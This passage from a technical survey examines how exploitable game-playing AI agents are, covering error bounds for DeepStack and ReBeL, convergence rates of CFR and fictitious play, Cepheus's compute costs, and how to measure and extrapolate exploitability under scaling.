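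The first term is harder to evaluate because $\varepsilon$ is the network's worst error, not its average. Suppose a network is wrong by 1% of the pot in 999 situations out of 1,000 and by the whole pot in the other one. Its average error is about 1.1% of the pot, but $\varepsilon$ is 100%.

Testing can't rule out such a case. The network's input includes a probability for every hand each player might hold. These probabilities vary continuously, so nobody can check every input. If 3,000 random tests turn up no large error, an evaluator can be 95% confident that large errors affect fewer than one in 1,000 situations drawn the same way. But an opponent may be able to reach the situations with large errors much more often than that.

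DeepStack's developers report that, on randomly generated situations, the network that estimates values at the start of the second betting round had an average loss of 0.008 of the pot in training and 0.034 on new situations. Some of this apparent error may be harmless, because a poker situation can have several equilibria that assign different values to individual hands. Even so, the averages don't provide a value of $\varepsilon$ for the theorem. Even with a known $\varepsilon$, the theorem wouldn't cover DeepStack's actual play, because DeepStack uses a restricted set of bet sizes.

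ReBeL combines this kind of search with self-play training. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) explain the approach with a card game in which only a referee sees the players' cards. Each player announces its probability of taking each action with every possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Everyone can then calculate the same probabilities for the hidden cards. ReBeL searches over these shared probabilities, called public belief states.

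Small errors in these beliefs can make play very exploitable. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where results involving scissors count double, the equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. If a search estimates that the opponent plays rock 40.01% of the time and paper 39.99%, its best reply is to play paper every time, which loses to scissors. ReBeL avoids this by stopping its search at a random iteration and using the beliefs from that iteration. Any one search may produce a poor policy, but the mixture over possible stopping points approximates an equilibrium.

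ReBeL's theorem states that if the network's error is at most $\delta$ at every belief state where a search can end, no player can gain more than

$$\delta C_1+\frac{\delta C_2}{\sqrt T}$$

by changing policy, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ again depend on the game. The $\delta$ in the second term is probably a misprint. Taken literally, the formula would make an agent with a perfect network unexploitable after one iteration of search, although the first iteration's policy can be very poor.

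Brown and colleagues also prove that training can make the network's error as small as desired, but only for an idealized network that stores the latest value for each belief state encountered in training. A real network has to generalize, and its accuracy depends on its training data. In a poker endgame, a network trained on random belief states learned nothing useful, while one trained on states from self-play worked well.

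In Liar's Dice, where exploitability was measured exactly, ReBeL's was at most 0.015 with one five-sided die per player, compared with 0.001 for CFR on the whole game. The figures were 0.024 and 0.002 with one six-sided die, and 0.017 and 0.002 with two three-sided dice. Both methods used 1,024 iterations, so ReBeL's learned values probably account for much of the difference.

The usual definition of exploitability also assumes a fixed policy, but a search program's choices can depend on its earlier searches. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes a broader measure, ε-soundness, which extends approximate equilibrium to programs that compute their policy during play. This measure defines the worst case for such a program, but computing a useful limit on it still requires bounds on the program's errors.

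### What blocks these methods in StarCraft and Dota

The main obstacle to CFR-style regret bounds is the length of the games. A player that chose between just two actions once per second could make $2^{600}$, or about $10^{180}$, sequences of choices in ten minutes, before counting the opponent's. Methods that sample games don't avoid the problem. Zhang and Sandholm point out that these methods' regret guarantees are vacuous unless the algorithm visits at least as many information sets as the game contains. A neural policy also doesn't store a regret for each information set, so there are no recorded regrets to add up.

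An abstraction would have to merge positions and moments in time, and researchers would have to prove how much each merger could change the result. A simulator that only plays games forward can produce examples of such changes, but it can't establish a limit that holds for every continuation. In a real-time game, a split-second delay can decide whether a unit survives and sometimes who wins. If two merged situations can lead to opposite results, with a win scoring 1 and a loss −1, the simple payoff bound on exploitability is 1, the maximum possible value.

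Search faces a different problem in StarCraft and Dota, where the players share little information. ReBeL's network needs a probability for every private situation consistent with what both players know. In hold'em, that means at most 1,326 hands per player. In StarCraft and Dota, each side sees only part of the map, so the probabilities would have to cover an enormous number of possible hidden moves. Brown and colleagues call ReBeL intractable for games with this little common knowledge, such as Recon Chess, a version of chess with hidden moves.

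Even a guarantee for each decision would have to be extremely tight. If the agent can lose up to $\varepsilon$ at every decision, it can lose up to $1{,}000\,\varepsilon$ in a game with 1,000 decisions. Guaranteeing a total loss below 0.1 would require proving that the network's error is below 0.0001 at every decision, including in situations that never came up in training.

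## Whether more compute removes exploitability

Exploitability might fall to zero with more training compute, even where nobody can prove a useful upper bound on it. Three claims support this view, and each is partly true: training methods converge to an equilibrium in theory, measured exploitability keeps falling as training continues, and larger networks approximate the right policy better. But it is hard to know how fast exploitability falls and whether the trend holds in games too large for a solver.

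### Convergence rates

Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in every finite two-player zero-sum game, but its speed varies enormously. For rock-paper-scissors, a fast case, Wang (2025) works out the exact sequence of moves in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*. The sequence implies that the average policy's exploitability after $t$ rounds is about $2/(3\sqrt t)$. That is 0.022 after 900 rounds and 0.0022 after 90,000, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many rounds.

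In 1959, Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at this square-root rate in every game. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, proved it for games whose payoffs are zero off the diagonal, provided a fixed rule breaks ties between best responses. The conjecture is false in general. The counterexample in Daskalakis and Pan's *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) needs an adversary to break ties, but Wang found one with no ties after the first move. Wang's game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that progress in one cancels progress in the others, and exploitability falls only as the inverse cube root of the number of rounds.

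Fictitious play can converge even more slowly. For any whole number $k\ge2$, *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which exploitability after $t$ iterations shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/k}$. With 76 actions per player, the rate is $t^{-1/8}$.

CFR's regret bound also shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, though *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) notes that CFR is often faster in practice. Some newer variants have better guarantees. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) proves that total regret can stay constant however long CFR runs, if the game has an equilibrium in which play can reach every decision point. *Linear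 Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) presents a variant whose latest policy eventually improves by a constant factor per round, and tests it on three matrix games where older versions stall.

| Method | How exploitability or its bound shrinks | Iterations for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Regret matching with linear convergence | constant factor per round | a fixed number more |
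| CFR with constant total regret | $1/T$ | 10 times as many |
| Standard CFR | $1/\sqrt T$ | 100 times |
| Fictitious play, rock-paper-scissors | $1/\sqrt t$ | 100 times |
| Fictitious play, ten-action game | $t^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times |
| Fictitious play, 76-action game | $t^{-1/8}$ | 100 million times |

None of these rates determines how exploitable an agent will be at a particular compute budget, because each leaves out a constant that depends on the game. In limit hold'em, that constant made CFR's general bound useless for the first $10^{26}$ iterations. A theorem that covers only the limit is even less informative, because an algorithm would satisfy it even if its exploitability stayed at the maximum for $10^{30}$ iterations and then dropped to zero.

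### How many policies double oracle needs

PSRO's guarantee comes from double oracle, which must stop eventually because it runs out of policies to add. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows how long that can take, using a game in which each player picks a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The player with the higher number scores 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick $n-1$.

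Suppose the highest number in either population is 500. The best response is 501, because it scores 2 while any larger number scores 1. The highest number in the populations can therefore rise by at most one per iteration. Until it reaches the largest number allowed, an opponent who picks the next number up wins every game.

The players can enter their numbers as $k$ binary digits, one at a time, without seeing each other's choices. The number of states is then only proportional to $k$, while $n$ is $2^k$. With 40 digits there are about 1.1 trillion numbers. If both starting policies are random, there is a one-in-four chance that both lie in the lower half, in which case double oracle needs at least about 550 billion iterations. Careful tie-breaking can't reduce this, because every best response is unique.

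This is a constructed worst case. Zhang and Sandholm prove exponential bounds for tree-form games such as poker, but only when an adversary breaks ties. They also note that in practice double oracle often produces strong play within tens or hundreds of iterations, even in games too large to enumerate. However, an agent that plays well can still be exploitable.

Variants of double oracle can have better guarantees. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) shows that one earlier variant can need exponentially many samples in the number of information sets, while the paper's own variant needs only polynomially many. The bound for online double oracle shrinks like $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$, where $k$ is now the size of the final population and $T$ the number of learning rounds. Virtual Double Oracle (Wang and colleagues) improves this to $\sqrt{k/T}$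 by giving each new policy the weight it would have had if it had been in the population from the start.

The improvement is a factor of $\sqrt{\ln k}$, or about 2.2 for the 130 or so policies in their Leduc experiment. It also depends on an assumption about how new policies arrive. A newcomer that immediately takes a share $q$ of play has an insertion cost of $\ln\frac{1}{1-q}$, which is 0.69 if it takes half and 4.6 if it takes 99%. The regret bound rises by this cost divided by the learning rate, which sets how strongly each round changes the mixture. The faster rate holds if each player's total insertion cost grows at most in proportion to $k$, which the researchers' measurements support but don't prove. If that total is at most $k$, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the learning rate is $\sqrt{2k/T}$, then

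$$\text{gain from switching within the population}\le 2\sqrt{\frac{2k}{T}}$$

summed over the two players. With 130 policies, the bound falls below 0.01 after about ten million rounds. It leaves out the discovery gap, which is what an opponent could win with a policy the population lacks. It also treats $k$ as given, although in the number-picking game $k$ could run into the billions.

### What it took to solve limit hold'em

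Cepheus is the best evidence that computation can nearly eliminate exploitability in a game people actually play. Bowling and colleagues ran CFR+ for 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each, a total of 900 core-years. After 1,579 iterations, exploitability was 0.986 mbb/g.

Memory was as much of an obstacle as time. The regrets and the policy would have taken 262 terabytes uncompressed. The team compressed them to 10.9 terabytes and stored them on the machines' disks.

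Bowling and colleagues plot exploitability against computation on logarithmic axes. If exploitability is proportional to $C^{-b}$ for an amount of computation $C$, the plot is a straight line with slope $-b$. The endpoints show that $b$ averaged well above 1/2, the exponent in CFR's general guarantee. If $b$ had been 1/2, the policy after a single iteration would have had an exploitability of only 39 mbb/g, almost as good as CFR-BR, the least exploitable earlier program in their comparison. If that policy's exploitability was instead somewhere between that of a player who always calls (1,163 mbb/g) and one who always raises (3,698 mbb/g), $b$ averaged between 0.96 and 1.12, and exploitability fell roughly in inverse proportion to computation.

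Forecasts depend heavily on $b$. Reaching 0.1 mbb/g would take about 9,000 core-years if $b$ stayed at 1, but almost 90,000 if it dropped to 1/2 later in the run. Game size matters even more. In the team's experience, a game with a thousand times as many information sets takes at least a thousand times as much computation. By that rule, solving no-limit hold'em the same way would take more than $10^{148}$ core-years.

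### Why a network may not follow a solver's curve

Each iteration of Cepheus's training updated every information set, so a situation that arises once in a billion games received as many updates as the first decision of the game. A network trained by self-play gets most of its experience in common situations. It can generalize to rare ones, which lets it play reasonably in games no solver could handle, but nothing guarantees that its errors in rare situations shrink as fast as a solver's.

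Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, measured how uneven this experience is. They ranked positions in Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate sections of the board, by how often they occurred in AlphaZero's training. Frequency fell roughly in inverse proportion to rank, so the millionth most common position occurred about a millionth as often as the most common one. They also compared the networks' evaluations with those of a perfect Connect Four solver and found larger errors on rarer positions, even though a conventional search could solve those positions more easily.

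The same experiments support the claim that larger networks approximate better, at least in Connect Four, where they made smaller errors on the solver's positions. In Checkers and in Oware, a board game about capturing seeds, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Captures empty the board in both games, so many games end in the same few positions, which become very common in the training data. The larger Oware networks evaluated these endings better but the openings worse. During training, the largest network got better at evaluating openings and then lost some of that improvement.

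Oware agents with different training settings reached higher ratings, so the decline did not come from agents approaching perfect play. Better training may prevent it, but these results show that a larger network doesn't automatically reduce the errors that matter most.

### Scaling studies and distance from perfect play

Researchers have published few studies of how reinforcement learning improves with compute, according to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), and the AlphaZero studies it describes measure Elo ratings. Some of these ratings can still give a lower bound on exploitability, because the researchers included a perfect player. If an agent is rated $D$ points below perfect play, a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the perfect player's average winnings per game are

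$$\frac{10^{D/400}-1}{10^{D/400}+1}$$

This is 0.89 at a distance of 500 points, 0.14 at 50 and 0.03 at 10.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play the connection game Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Over part of the compute range on each board size, every tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 rating points, until the agents matched a program that plays perfectly. Search could partly replace training. A model with ten times the training compute needed about a fifteenth of the search to reach the same rating.

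The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each increase in board size. On the 9×9 board, nearly perfect play took just under three hours on one GPU. If the trend continued to 19×19, the same GPU would need almost 100,000 years.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar trends in Connect Four and Pentago. An agent with twice the training compute of its opponent would score about 59%, compared with two thirds in Hex. Their largest Connect Four agents came within 10 rating points of a perfect solver in matches against it.

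These matches can still hide serious flaws in an agent. In a lost position, every move loses against correct replies, so a perfect player has no reason to choose the move that the agent would answer wrongly, whereas an exploiter looks for that move. An agent's rating can also keep rising while its worst-case performance stays the same. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that in a game without draws whose best strategy is unknown, strength against a fixed opponent may be unbounded. A Go agent's loss rate could fall from one game in a thousand to one in a million while its exploitability remains 1.

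Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, compared AlphaZero's individual moves with exact solvers in Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. The researchers recorded 60 self-play games for each setting, from three training runs. They also tested a version that used the same search budget but learned from the solver's best moves as well as from its own games:

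| Game | AlphaZero: correct moves | AlphaZero: perfect games | With solver's moves: correct moves | With solver's moves: perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 0 of 60 | 85% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 61% | 0 of 60 | 95% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |

The Connect Four figures overstate the problem somewhat. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so a move that wins more slowly counts as wrong. The Chomp errors are real because each one turns a won position into a lost one.

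Board size alone doesn't explain the Chomp results, because AlphaZero found every winning move in sample games on a 10×10 board, which is larger than the 9×10 one. Square boards, unlike rectangular ones, have a simple winning plan, which is to leave two arms of equal length and then copy each of the opponent's moves in the other arm.

Kong and colleagues suspect that self-play gives too weak a training signal. In their Connect Four games, the player to move was theoretically lost in 814 positions but won from 117 of them because the opponent missed the win. The network then learned from those results to rate the positions as good. Longer training on the same kind of games might repeat the error. The study compared only final agents at one budget, so it can't show how much extra compute would help.

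Even perfect self-play games don't show that an agent is unexploitable. The Chomp agent played all 60 self-play games correctly on the 10×11 board, but it chose a correct move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random play. An opponent could try to steer the game toward one of the other six.

### How to extrapolate a curve

To forecast exploitability, an evaluator can train the same kind of agent with several budgets and fit

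$$E(C)=E_\infty+a\,C^{-b}$$

where $E_\infty$ is the level that more compute won't reduce. Two measurements are enough to estimate $b$ if $E_\infty$ is zero, but they can't show whether it is. Suppose the true curve is $0.05+0.35/\sqrt C$:

| Compute | True exploitability | Forecast from the first two points, assuming no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| 100 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
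| 10,000 | 0.054 | 0.010 |

The curve is bending by the third measurement, but a little noise could hide the bend. By the last row, the measured value is five times the forecast. A fixed-strength regularization penalty can produce such a floor.

Forecasts from real results are very sensitive to small differences in the measurements. In Goofspiel, the exploiters that Holeček and Lisý trained won 0.448, summed over both seats, from regularized Nash dynamics after 20,000 batches and 0.356 after 30,000. A power law through those two points, with no floor, would reach 0.1 after about 280,000 batches. For magnetic mirror descent, the figures were 0.741 and 0.732, and the same calculation gives more than $10^{28}$ times the existing training, which shows only that the curve was nearly flat.

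Both forecasts have another weakness: they use attacks with a fixed budget. Suppose an agent's true exploitability is always 0.5, but an exploiter with budget $A$ finds only a fraction $A/(A+0.1C)$ of it, where $C$ is the agent's training compute:

| Agent's compute | Measured with a fixed attack budget of 10 | Measured with an attack budget of 10% of the agent's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.455 | 0.250 |
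| 100 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.250 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.250 |

The agent hasn't improved in the first series of measurements. Its measured exploitability falls steadily toward zero only because the attack has become weaker relative to the agent. Increasing the attack budget along with the agent's compute removes this false trend, but the measured value is still only half the true one. Testing each agent with several attack budgets is therefore useful, provided one is large enough for the exploiter's winnings to level off.

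Successful attacks on the Go program KataGo needed more compute in 2024 than in 2022, but about the same fraction of the compute used to train KataGo. An evaluator who kept to the 2022 attack budget could have found no successful attack and wrongly concluded that the weakness had been fixed.

Researchers who study language models must also choose how to measure exploitability. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures, among other things, how much training a text classifier needs before a fixed-budget attack succeeds at most 10% of the time. By that measure, scaling helped on a movie-review task. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how exploitable models are per unit of attack compute. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters reduced that figure 19.7-fold for one attack but only 2.6-fold for another, so the trend for a single attack may not describe the worst case.

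### Will the gap close?

The case for optimism is that extra compute has often replaced careful design. Straka and colleagues conclude that plain self-play is enough for superhuman strength in Generals.io "given enough compute". In a smaller experiment, agents with hand-designed rewards led agents without them by 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training, but by only 90 after 48. If compute can replace these rewards, it might also replace the exploiters and opponent pools that developers use to make agents robust. In the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, exploitability was also still falling for every method after 10 million steps.

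Pessimists argue that an attacker needs only one weakness, while the developer has to remove them all. Suppose an agent could have 1,000 independent weaknesses and training has a 99.9% chance of removing each one. The chance that none remains is only 37%. Raising that to 90% would require about a 99.99% chance of removing each weakness.

Attackers don't always keep this advantage, as Cepheus shows. Its training covered every situation, and its exploitability measures the combined effect of all its remaining errors. The argument that attackers keep the advantage is much stronger for a network that sees only a tiny fraction of the game. Even then, the weaknesses may not be independent, and learning one general principle can remove thousands of related errors. KataGo apparently never learned such a principle for cyclic attacks.

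The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well networks generalize to situations they haven't seen, and whether that improves with scale. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which studied models that process images and text, offers some support for both sides. Extra computation at the time of use made the models more robust to attack when their training had prepared them for it, but better results on ordinary data didn't necessarily mean better results under attack.

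A direct test would train networks of several sizes with increasing amounts of compute and measure their exact exploitability, which does not depend on the strength of any particular attack. Exact exploitability can be computed in the five games used by Rudolph and colleagues, but the largest has only 27 million information sets, so a run of a billion steps would visit each about 37 times on average. By then, the network would no longer have to rely mainly on generalization, and the result would be weak evidence about StarCraft or no-limit hold'em. Longer runs need larger games in which exact exploitability is still quick to compute.
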